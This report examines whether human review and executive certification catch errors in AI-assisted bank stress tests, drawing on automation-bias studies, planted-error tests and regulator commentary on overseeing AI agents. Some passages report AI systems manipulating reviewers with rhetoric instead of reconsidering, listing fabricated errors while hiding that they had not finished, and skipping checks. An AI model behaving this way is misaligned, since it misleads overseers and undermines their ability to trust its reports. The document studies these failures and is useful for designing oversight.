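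A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether AI output is correct. The Evidence-Based Investor describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly made an AI assistant answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence rose by 11.7 points overall, even though about half the AI's answers were faulty. A manager may therefore feel sure about a sub-certification only because the AI's answer was persuasive.

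### Accountants and analysts

Studies of finance professionals have more realistic participants but usually less control over the errors. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, among accountants using AI software in their ordinary work, senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. Bookkeeping has clearer right answers than a stress test, and a confidence flag only helps if it appears when the output is likely to be wrong. The tree model in the earlier example would output its $4bn loss estimate with no warning that it had gone beyond its data.

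The work of financial analysts is closer to the subject of this report. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied the data company FactSet's addition of AI to its platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%, especially when they already had a heavy workload. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of putting so much information together. The study was a natural experiment on making forecasts rather than checking them, so it doesn't measure how often people catch errors, but it suggests that a longer and better-sourced report can come with a worse forecast.

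Two other designs come closer to what a bank would want to know. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered for January 2026, has HR and finance professionals review the same drafts with planted errors, telling some that a human employee wrote them and others that "an AI employee" did. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose to test whether auditors who automate one task show worse judgement on the next. The registration and the proposal describe only designs, so it remains unclear how finance professionals would do.

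### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to work that a machine already appears to be doing.

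People can also trust a machine too little. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Gies Business (2026) describes a version of it among auditors, who may discount good AI-supported advice when it makes them feel their own skills are inadequate.

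*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both partly reflected the same evidence. A CFO would make the second mistake by counting an AI summary and a risk manager's opinion as two reasons to believe a loss figure when the manager had relied only on that summary.

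In the best-known field study of people changing a computer's forecasts, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies, whose planners could adjust the software's forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which the researchers took as a sign of optimism.

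A bank's overlays are the same kind of adjustment, except that optimism usually means lower projected losses. The study therefore gives some support for checking reductions in projected losses most closely and asking for a good reason before any small change. But unlike sales planners, who soon learn whether they were right, stress-test staff almost never find out, so they have less chance to improve.

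In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to make decisions worse and content creation better, and it tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI alone. The radiology study fits the average result. Brodeur's experiment fits the last finding less well, because people alone far outperformed the AI-led teams, yet they found fewer major errors when ChatGPT was added.

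In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on the earlier research, he argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The newer experiments support asking for evidence that oversight works. They don't show that human review is useless, though. In Brodeur's experiment, people working alone found more major errors than the other reviewers.

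### What affects how many errors people catch

Subject expertise helps people catch errors in AI output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In most of the nine, participants had little stake in the task or were working outside their field. When experts did realistic work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is good news for bank validators, but confidence with technology isn't the same as expertise in the subject. In the Greek experiment, younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers deferred to the AI most.

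A deadline's effect on reviewers is hard to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. But a deadline also limits how much a reviewer can check. If tracing one figure to its source takes five minutes, tracing all 200 figures in a draft takes almost 17 hours. A reviewer who gets the draft on the last afternoon will read it for tone because there isn't time to trace most of the figures.

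Fluent prose makes errors harder to catch, since an explanation that reads well can seem better founded than it is. Asking the tool to defend its analysis may not help. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a language model's analysis, it responded with more arguments and emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that this compromises the practice of having a person check the machine. A reviewer who doubts a 2009 loss rate is better off checking the loan records than asking the model to defend the figure.

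According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check an explanation such as "Office losses were 7.5% in this table, row 14" in a minute. Three paragraphs on why remote working hurts office landlords mostly give the reviewer more reasons to accept the figure, rather than a way to check it.

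The same research suggests that people rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The officer could write down an expected range for losses before opening the results. In the tree-model example, an officer who had written "$5bn to $7bn" would want to know why the projection was only $4bn, while one who saw the $4bn first could easily think of reasons why it was right. The range needs a basis, such as losses in the last recession, because an unsupported range is not a useful check on the projection.

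### What a 60% catch rate leaves behind

Even a decent catch rate can leave a filing with errors. Suppose AI tools produce 10,000 outputs, of which 2% contain a material error. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs. The share of approved outputs that are still wrong is

0.02 × 0.40 ÷ (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.85%.

A second reviewer with the same rates, who works independently and must also approve each output, brings this down to

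0.02 × 0.40² ÷ (0.02 × 0.40² + 0.98 × 0.95²) = 0.36%.

Now suppose both reviewers read the same summary, and it omits the information needed to spot 30% of the errors. Both reviewers miss all of those. To keep each one's overall catch rate at 60%, assume that each catches six-sevenths of the other errors, independently of the other reviewer.

| Review | Wrong outputs approved | Sound outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
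|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One reviewer | 80 | 9,310 | 0.85% |
| Two independent reviewers | 32 | 8,845 | 0.36% |
| Two reviewers, same summary | 63 | 8,845 | 0.71% |

The independent second reviewer stops another 48 wrong outputs, and the one with the summary stops 17. The two reviewers cost about the same and reject the same number of sound outputs, so the bank would do better to send the second reviewer to the underlying records.

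Reviewers also spend much of their effort on false alarms. The first reviewer rejects 120 wrong outputs and 490 sound ones, so four out of five objections are mistaken. Colleagues may start to treat that reviewer as a nuisance, even though most objections will be false alarms at this level of accuracy when errors are rare.

The officer signs for the whole filing. If it contains 200 AI outputs with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one wrong output gets past a single reviewer is 80% (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). With two independent reviewers, it is still 47%. These rates are assumptions, and a bank would have to measure its own, but the officer should expect review to reduce errors without removing them all.

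### The doubts of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board

By 2026 financial authorities were openly questioning the "human in the loop", where a person approves what an AI system does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

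Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, spoke the next month at the ECB's forum in Sintra. In her speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she said that relying on a person to oversee every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", Computer Weekly reported. She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary.

Firms had been telling the Bank much the same. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from February, members noted that keeping a person in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. In the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from regulated firms also questioned the idea, and several thought that traditional validation could not continue as it is. These participants are well placed to judge, but they also have an interest in cheaper checks.

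The Financial Stability Board (2026) included 12 draft practices in its June consultation on AI, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the one on oversight. The FSB favours having people set limits on what AI agents may do, because approving each decision does not scale. It expects AI to do more of the monitoring as agents multiply and to alert people when something drifts. Firms and individuals would remain accountable.

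These doubts are convincing for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, but weaker for a stress test that a bank files once a year. Nobody can sensibly approve 5,000 database queries, but a person can examine the dozen steps in which the agent left out or changed a record, and a committee can examine every large overlay. Holding an officer accountable doesn't replace this review, because the officer still needs some way to find out that 5% of the card accounts are missing.

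Some evidence also supports keeping a person involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier investments. This counters the worry that people will make good AI output worse by changing it. However, the study measured average quality and trust, not error detection. A supervisor who trusts a forecast more because a person approved it needs to know whether that person found any errors.

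People may also have information that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that background information about patients improved radiologists' performance, although AI predictions did not. A manager at a bank may know that it has just sold a card portfolio or that a big tenant is about to leave. In its first observations on good and poor AI practice, in October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called for human oversight and for senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500.

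### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors and counting how many they report. It could copy the design of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which planted 36 errors in a research paper written by an AI system. Every reviewer got the same paper and code and about an hour to work. For each problem they reported, reviewers had to write a short summary, give its location and explain it, which makes it harder to get credit for a vague suspicion.

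The bank should plant the kinds of errors its tools make. For the invented bank, these would include the missing accounts, a credit-card loss rate used for office loans, and a projection that stops rising at 8% unemployment. The bank should also include sound outputs that look odd and count how often reviewers reject them, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

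A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Pooling results across several reviewers and rehearsals would also narrow the range, but it would hide differences between them.

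Planted errors also allow a crude estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and six real ones. If real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 of them, so about four are still in the document. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Planted errors are often cruder than real ones, which would make reviewers seem better at finding errors than they are and the estimate of remaining errors too low.

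The bank should run the test on a copy, probably in an autumn rehearsal, because a planted error left in the real filing would be a false figure that someone at the bank knew about. But reviewers who know it is a rehearsal may look harder than they would in late March. They may also be more alert than usual because 20 planted errors among 200 figures is an error rate of 10%, five times the 2% in the earlier example. The bank should probably treat the share of errors caught in the test as an upper limit on the share reviewers would catch in a real filing.

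### Using a second AI system as the checker

Researchers have run many more planted-error tests on AI checkers than on bank reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used astrophysics and machine learning papers, the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the most subtle errors, while open-weight models caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. Systems differ so much that a bank has to test the particular one it uses.

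Pooling several checkers helps because their errors only partly overlap, but it also pools their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If a checker caught 71% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of sound outputs, it would flag 142 wrong outputs and 980 sound ones in the earlier batch of 10,000, so only about one flag in eight would mark a real error. Someone would have to review all 1,122 flagged outputs, which brings back the problem of volume that made human review hard in the first place.

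AI checkers can also miss errors when given many documents at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 papers. The language model they tested found 50% of them when it read documents one at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference that could be due to chance. In large batches it found only 2.8%. Its output listed errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", and did not disclose that the model had failed to finish. An invented loss rate would be harder to recognize as false. A bank can reduce the problem by giving the checker one document at a time and using ordinary software to confirm that every passage it quotes exists.

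How much a reviewer checks also depends on its instructions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose, it almost always checked everything or nothing. Its prompt said that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so nine lookups were worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes ÷ 600). At an error rate of 2%, skipping them saved time on average. A mistake in a regulatory filing can easily lose a bank more than ten hours, and at the same 2% error rate, full checking saves time once a missed error loses more than 22.5 hours. A bank that lets the checker decide how much to check should give it a realistic estimate of the consequences of a missed error, or tell it to check every line.

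The order of the checks also matters. A reviewer who sees a clean AI report first may stop looking for problems the AI did not flag, which is a classic error of omission. It is safer for reviewers to record their own findings before seeing the AI's.

Even then, the two may miss the same thing. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The accounts that the invented bank's agent dropped are also omissions, as are doubts that appear in a validation report but are left out of the slide deck. For the accounts, at least, a simple comparison with the ledger is enough to find what is missing.

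## Does personal accountability improve what is reported?

An officer whose career depends on the signature has more reason to look for errors than most participants in those experiments had. The strength of that incentive depends on what happens to the officer if a signed report turns out to be wrong, and for projections, usually nothing happens. Researchers who have studied certified accounts and named auditors disagree about whether accountability helps. There is also evidence, some of it disputed, that banks adjust their models when the results affect their capital requirements.

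### The cost of a careless signature

The argument for certification has four premises. The officer can affect the quality of the report. If the report contains an error, someone will find it. That person will be able to trace the error to something the officer did or failed to do. And the penalty is large enough for the officer to care about. The last three give a simple formula for an officer who signs a report with an error in it:

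expected cost of signing carelessly = chance that someone finds the error × chance that they trace it to the officer × penalty

Suppose the penalty is worth $5m to the officer, counting fines, legal bills and lost pay. The other figures below are also invented.

| | Error in actual data | Error in a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone finds it | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that they trace it to the officer | 20% | 2% |
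| Penalty | $5m | $5m |
| Expected cost | $300,000 | $5,000 |

An error in a stress-test projection is hard to find because the recession it assumes may never happen. Even if someone decides that the projected losses were too low, a wrong forecast made in good faith breaks no rule. To hold the certifying officer responsible, they would need evidence of what the officer knew or ignored.

The first premise matters because checking lowers the officer's expected penalty only if it prevents errors. If careful checking would catch half of them, it saves the officer an expected $150,000 on the data and $2,500 on the projection. An officer who values the time and effort of checking at $20,000 would check the data and skip the projection. For the projection to be worth checking, the penalty would have to rise to $40m, or the chance of finding the error would have to rise from 5% to 40%. Few officers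 could pay $40m, so better detection is more realistic.

Careful reading can increase the officer's risk. An officer who reads on page 140 of the development document that an equally accurate model predicts higher losses has to account for that knowledge later, unlike one who read only the slides. Courts can punish deliberate ignorance, but only if someone proves it was deliberate. Many officers check projections anyway, perhaps out of professional pride, which the formula leaves out.

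### What investors made of the 2002 certifications

In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the CEOs and CFOs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2bn to certify their accounts under oath, in most cases by 14 August.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies with the August certification deadline and called certification a "non-event". Share prices didn't react significantly, whether or not a company certified. Over 95% of the companies certified, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-known accounting trouble. Haslem said in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007) that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad.

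In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2003) studied 40 bank holding companies and reached a different conclusion. Hirtle estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of bank shares, and treated the rest of a day's movement as an "abnormal return". On the day a bank certified, the abnormal return averaged 0.2% to 0.3% and was not statistically significant. But when the first two banks certified on 31 July, shares in the banks that had yet to certify also rose, by an average of 0.45% to 0.75%. Investors may have taken the first signatures as a sign that the others would follow. The combined gain over the two days was 0.85% to 1%, or $170m to $200m for a bank worth $20bn. The next 25 largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover, had no significant gain.

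One explanation is that outsiders find banks unusually hard to value, so they learn more from a signature. An average over 688 companies could easily hide an effect on 40 of them. But studies of companies in general have also produced conflicting results. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found positive abnormal returns for certifying companies, with higher returns for those under investigation and those that had used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Griffin and Lont (2003) found that prices became more volatile around the key dates. They also criticised Bhattacharya's team for including the event days in their measure of normal volatility, which makes an unusual reaction harder to detect.

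These studies are weak evidence on whether certification improves reporting, because they measure what investors believed. The order covered accounts for 2001 and the first part of 2002. Companies had already published many of them, so a signature could reassure investors but do little to improve the figures. The FR Y-14 attestation can't even reassure investors, because they never see it. Hirtle found preliminary signs of a longer effect, since analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks varied less over the next year. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed much else in that year.

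*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that had voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to use accounting choices to raise their reported profits. However, honest managers are probably more willing to certify voluntarily, so the difference doesn't show that signing made anyone more honest.

### Named audit partners

Audits offer a better test because researchers can compare accounts from before and after a country starts naming the partner in charge of each audit. They often look at discretionary accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting judgement and that the company's circumstances don't explain. Large discretionary accruals, positive or negative, suggest that managers are adjusting profit towards a figure they want.

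| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK partners sign from 2009 | Carcello and Li (2013) | Audit quality and fees rose |
| UK partners sign from 2009 | *The facade of accountability* (2025) | Earnings manipulation rose |
| Dutch partners sign | Blay and colleagues (2014) | No substantial change in quality |
| US firms name partners from 2017 | Burke and colleagues (2019) | Quality and fees rose |
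| US firms name partners from 2017 | Cunningham and colleagues (2019) | No significant effect on eight of nine quality measures |

The two British results contradict each other. Carcello and Li compared British companies with American and other European ones, while *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared them with companies in four European markets that had already required signatures. The later study describes the signature as largely ceremonial and attributes this to pressures such as partners' need to keep clients. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied the Netherlands, with Britain as the comparison, in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*. They calculated that their tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

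The American studies of naming audit partners disagree because they use different comparisons. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits in the first year of naming. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also found improvements on some measures when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. They then added a comparison group of companies that had already named their partner at shareholder meetings, for which the rule changed little. Audits of newly affected companies did not improve significantly more than audits of this group, so something other than the rule could have caused the improvement. A bank that sees fewer errors the year after it introduces sub-certifications could likewise be wrong to credit them, especially if it also replaced its data systems.

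Cunningham and colleagues found that companies recognised bad news faster after the rule. Audit fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had named partners early, but not compared with a second group. The study found little other effect, and its estimate for discretionary accruals was fairly precise. The plausible effect ranged from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, which rules out a fall as large as the 0.041 that Carcello and Li estimated for Britain.

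American audit firms name the partner only in a separate form, while British partners sign the audit report. American partners also already face lawsuits and an active regulator, so there may be little accountability left to add. The same could be true of the CFOs who attest to the FR Y-14, since they already certify their banks' public accounts.

The effect of signing may also depend on personality. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) reports an experiment on naming and signing in which the effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. This is a little discouraging, because regulators would most like a signature to restrain the people who care least about norms.

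The American audit regulator argued in 2009 that the act of signing has a psychological effect of its own. A famous 2012 study seemed to support a version of this idea. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. They later helped run replications, which failed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. People still cite the finding, but it gives a bank no good reason to move its signature line. The retraction doesn't settle whether signing is better than not signing, since the study mainly compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom.

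### Britain's senior managers

Around 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) said that the UK regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA also found that senior people took more responsibility and that it and firms could hold them to account more easily.

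This is weak evidence about the quality of reports. Reid's *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* notes that the survey covered 120 firms, under a tenth of the about 1,500 that the PRA regulated. Firms were giving their own supervisor their views on its rules, and "individual behaviour" could mean anything from better minutes to better models. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the evaluation also identified drawbacks, such as less diverse recruitment. A count of the errors in firms' submissions before and after the regime began in 2016 would have been more useful.

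HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) proposed to reduce the regime's burden without undermining high standards. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the government and regulators want to cut that burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust. One proposal would shorten the legal deadline for decisions on senior appointments to two months. The *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (April 2026) set out the first phase of the PRA's reforms and repeated that the regime was widely thought to have made firms safer.

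If paperwork accounts for most of the burden, the regulators could well halve that burden without changing what a manager has to lose. They could also record the quality of stress-test submissions before and after the change. If quality held up, the discarded paperwork probably contributed little to it.

### Do banks shade their models?

Banks have an incentive to choose models that make them look safer when the results affect how much capital they need. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) reviews several studies that suggest some banks do choose models this way.

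Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied American, Canadian and European banks and found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its own measures of trading risk became less informative in the following quarter. Plosser and Santos (2014) used US supervisory data on syndicated loans, which several banks share, and found that banks with little capital gave lower estimates of risk, as they would if they were trying to improve their capital ratios. In Germany, Behn and colleagues (2016) found that banks' internal models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans made under the model-based rules had higher losses than other loans, though banks held less capital against them.

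Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for the same behaviour in stress tests. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's tests, publishes each bank's projected loss rates in detail. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these rates to estimate each bank's loss model for 2014 and again for 2016, following the method from the back-test by Philippon and colleagues. They could then estimate what a bank's 2014 model would have projected under the 2016 scenario.

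*How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (2018), a summary written by the researchers, reports that total projected credit losses would have been about 28% higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. Across 50 banks, those with the largest increases from the new scenario tended to have the largest reductions from model changes. For example, suppose a bank projected losses of $4bn in 2014. With the same loans, its 2014 model would have projected $5bn under the 2016 scenario, but its 2016 model projected $4.2bn. The new scenario added $1bn and the new model removed $0.8bn.

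The average reduction was worth 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, but the average for the ten banks that gained most was 15%. For the invented bank, these would be $0.2bn and $1.8bn. Investors seem to have noticed, because share prices rose more at banks with larger reductions. The cost of insuring against those banks' default also rose more. It should have fallen if investors had believed that the loans were safer.

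However, both calculations use the $5bn, which is an estimate. If the right figure was $4.6bn, the scenario added only $0.6bn and the new model removed only $0.4bn. An overestimate therefore exaggerates both the scenario's effect and the new model's reduction, so errors in the estimates could create part of the pattern. They would also inflate the 15%, because the ten banks with the largest measured reductions probably include some whose estimates were too high.

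*Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* (Kok, 2018), a critique by an ECB stress-test specialist, tested the result further. The published projections already include changes that supervisors asked for, so Kok also used the banks' first submissions. The effect was stronger in two of four versions but not statistically significant in the other two. Kok then counted only changes in how strongly losses responded to the economy. The apparent gaming disappeared with five other sets of economic variables, and with one of them the relationship clearly reversed. Kok sympathised with the conclusion but doubted that the draft could firmly support it. A peer-reviewed version of the draft appeared in a journal in 2024.

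Some evidence points the other way. Philippon and colleagues found no bias in the 2014 tests related to a bank's size or type of owner. Niepmann and Stebunovs themselves found that the models' overall ability to predict actual losses stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Together, the studies suggest that some shading is likely, but its size in stress tests is uncertain. American banks have less to gain from shading their company-run tests, because only the Federal Reserve's projection enters the capital buffer formula. They may still want a result that makes planned dividends look affordable to their own directors.

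The European result also shows how hard it is to hold an individual responsible, because the pattern appears only when someone compares dozens of banks. Each bank may have had a reasonable explanation for its new model, and supervisors had already reviewed the projections. Each bank's CFO could honestly have certified its procedures.

### AI and the choice of model

AI makes it easier to build many models and pick a convenient one. Suppose the invented bank can build any number of models that fit past losses equally well. Their projected losses in the severe scenario follow a bell curve with a mean of $4bn and a standard deviation of $0.3bn. If the bank keeps the model with the lowest projection, it can expect the following results.

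| Models tried | Expected lowest loss | Final CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00bn | 11.00% |
| 5 | $3.65bn | 11.35% |
| 100 | $3.25bn | 11.75% |
| 1,000 | $3.03bn | 11.97% |

An analyst might try five models by hand before the deadline, while an AI agent could try a hundred overnight. The extra 0.75 points comes entirely from choosing which model to report, which doesn't require anyone to enter a false number, and the chosen model would pass any test of its fit to past data.

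Projected losses can be biased downward without anyone intending it. A manager might tell an agent to "improve" the model each time the losses look high, and stop when they look reasonable. The manager never asks for lower losses, but the process tends to produce them. The officer may never learn that the discarded models existed, so a penalty that depends on what the officer knew would have little effect.

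The same technology could make shading easier to detect. If the bank logs every model the agent tried, a validator can see where the chosen one ranks by projected losses. A bank that ignored projected losses when choosing would land in the lowest 5% about once in 20 tries. If it made a fresh choice each year, it would land there three years in a row only once in 8,000 times. Supervisors could also use the loan data they already receive to build their own set of equally accurate models for each bank. No one seems to have published a study of whether AI has made shading more or less common.

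The log only helps if it is complete, and a bank could hide its search by running it somewhere else. A simpler safeguard is to hide the stress projections from the developers and their agent until the bank has chosen its model. They would see how well each model fits past losses, but not which one gives the best capital ratio. If the bank later rejects the chosen model, it should record the reason and show the officer the results from both that model and its replacement.

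### Taking the blame for a machine

Another objection is that certification punishes the wrong person. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone" in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, a human operator with limited control took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation.

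A CFO who signs for an AI-generated projection after seeing only a summary could be in a similar position. The deterrence argument assumes that the officer can affect the result. If the officer can't, the threat of punishment is useless as well as unfair. It may also do harm, because the bank and its supplier are under less pressure to fix the system once the CFO has resigned.

A CFO who doesn't control how a boosted-tree model calculates card losses can still refuse to use it, insist on a challenger model, demand the validation report or keep an AI agent out of the final tables. Personal accountability gives the CFO a reason to do this before the bank depends on the system. Unlike pilots and plant operators, who rarely choose the machines they work with, a CFO usually has a say in what the finance department uses.

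Whether the CFO can realistically refuse the agent's work depends on the date. In October, the bank still has time to find another way to assemble the tables. On 30 March, with the filing due on 5 April, refusing may leave the bank with nothing to file unless it has kept an older method ready, such as the regression and a tested program for the tables. Running both methods costs money every year, and a bank that bought the agent to save money will be tempted to drop the old one.

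The objection is stronger for the managers who sign sub-certifications. The head of card lending may have to use an agent head office chose, on a schedule someone else set, and still certify that the data are right. If that manager can't stop the agent or reject its work, the signature mainly provides someone to blame. The bank should either give the manager that power or have whoever chose the agent sign for it.

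Accountability can also make officers too cautious. Accounting firms warned that partners who feared for their reputations would order unnecessary checks, and the 4% rise in fees is consistent with that. A CFO might reject a more accurate machine-learning model because a familiar regression is easier to defend after a bad year. That caution would have helped in the earlier example, where the trees stopped responding at 8% unemployment. With a well-tested model, it would make the forecast worse, and the officer would be unlikely to face a penalty.

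## Where has sign-off caught or missed serious errors?

In four well-documented banking errors, the people meant to catch a wrong figure missed it, and whoever found it was often working on something else. JPMorgan's error was in a risk model, Bank of America's in the data behind a capital plan, Metro Bank's in a statement to investors, and Citigroup's in the capital figures of a London subsidiary. Modern AI did not cause any of the four, but AI tools can easily make the same kinds of mistake, such as putting a wrong formula in a program or applying a rule from the wrong rulebook. A fifth case involved generative AI, but in a consultants' report rather than a financial filing.

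### JPMorgan's risk model, 2012

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By early 2012 it held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank measured the risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. VaR is a forecast, though usually for just one day ahead. On 13 April the bank reported an average VaR of $67m for the office in its first-quarter earnings release, which no officer had to certify.

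The figure came from a new model that ran on spreadsheets. One of them was supposed to compare the change in a rate with the rate's average level:

relative change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ ((new rate + old rate) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided each change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 120, the change should have been 20 ÷ 110, or 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 20 ÷ 220, or 9%. This halved every change, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported, based on the bank's own inquiry, that the error lowered the VaR. The bank's old model gave $129m for the same quarter, but some of the gap between the two models may come from the new model's method rather than the mistake.

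The model had passed an independent review. The reviewers noted that staff did the calculation by hand on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). The magazine *CFO* reported that a risk committee approved the model anyway and that the bank never automated the calculation. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it, and its chief risk officer was new to the job.

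*JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, in Project Finance International, reports that someone in another part of the bank spotted an error in the office's VaR calculation, but staff treated it as a one-off. They found the division mistake only after the bank had dropped the model in May. Anyone could have found it in minutes by opening the formula and checking two rates with a calculator. The reviewers had examined the model's design, but the error was in the spreadsheet that implemented it.

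The position lost about $6bn. The traders caused that loss, but the spreadsheet error made the position look safer while the bank could still have reduced it. In 2013 American and British regulators fined JPMorgan $920m for failings around the trades. The bank also had to cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459m because traders had valued their positions too generously. The chief executive and the CFO had certified those accounts. Regulators pursued people in the investment office, and the bank halved the chief executive's bonus, but neither officer faced a case over the certificate.

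### Bank of America's capital plan, 2014

Early in 2014, Bank of America sent the Federal Reserve its capital plan and the data for that year's stress test. The Federal Reserve accepted the plan in March, which allowed the bank to raise its dividend and buy back $4bn of shares. The bank's directors had approved the plan, but no officer had attested to the data because the FR Y-14 attestation did not exist yet.

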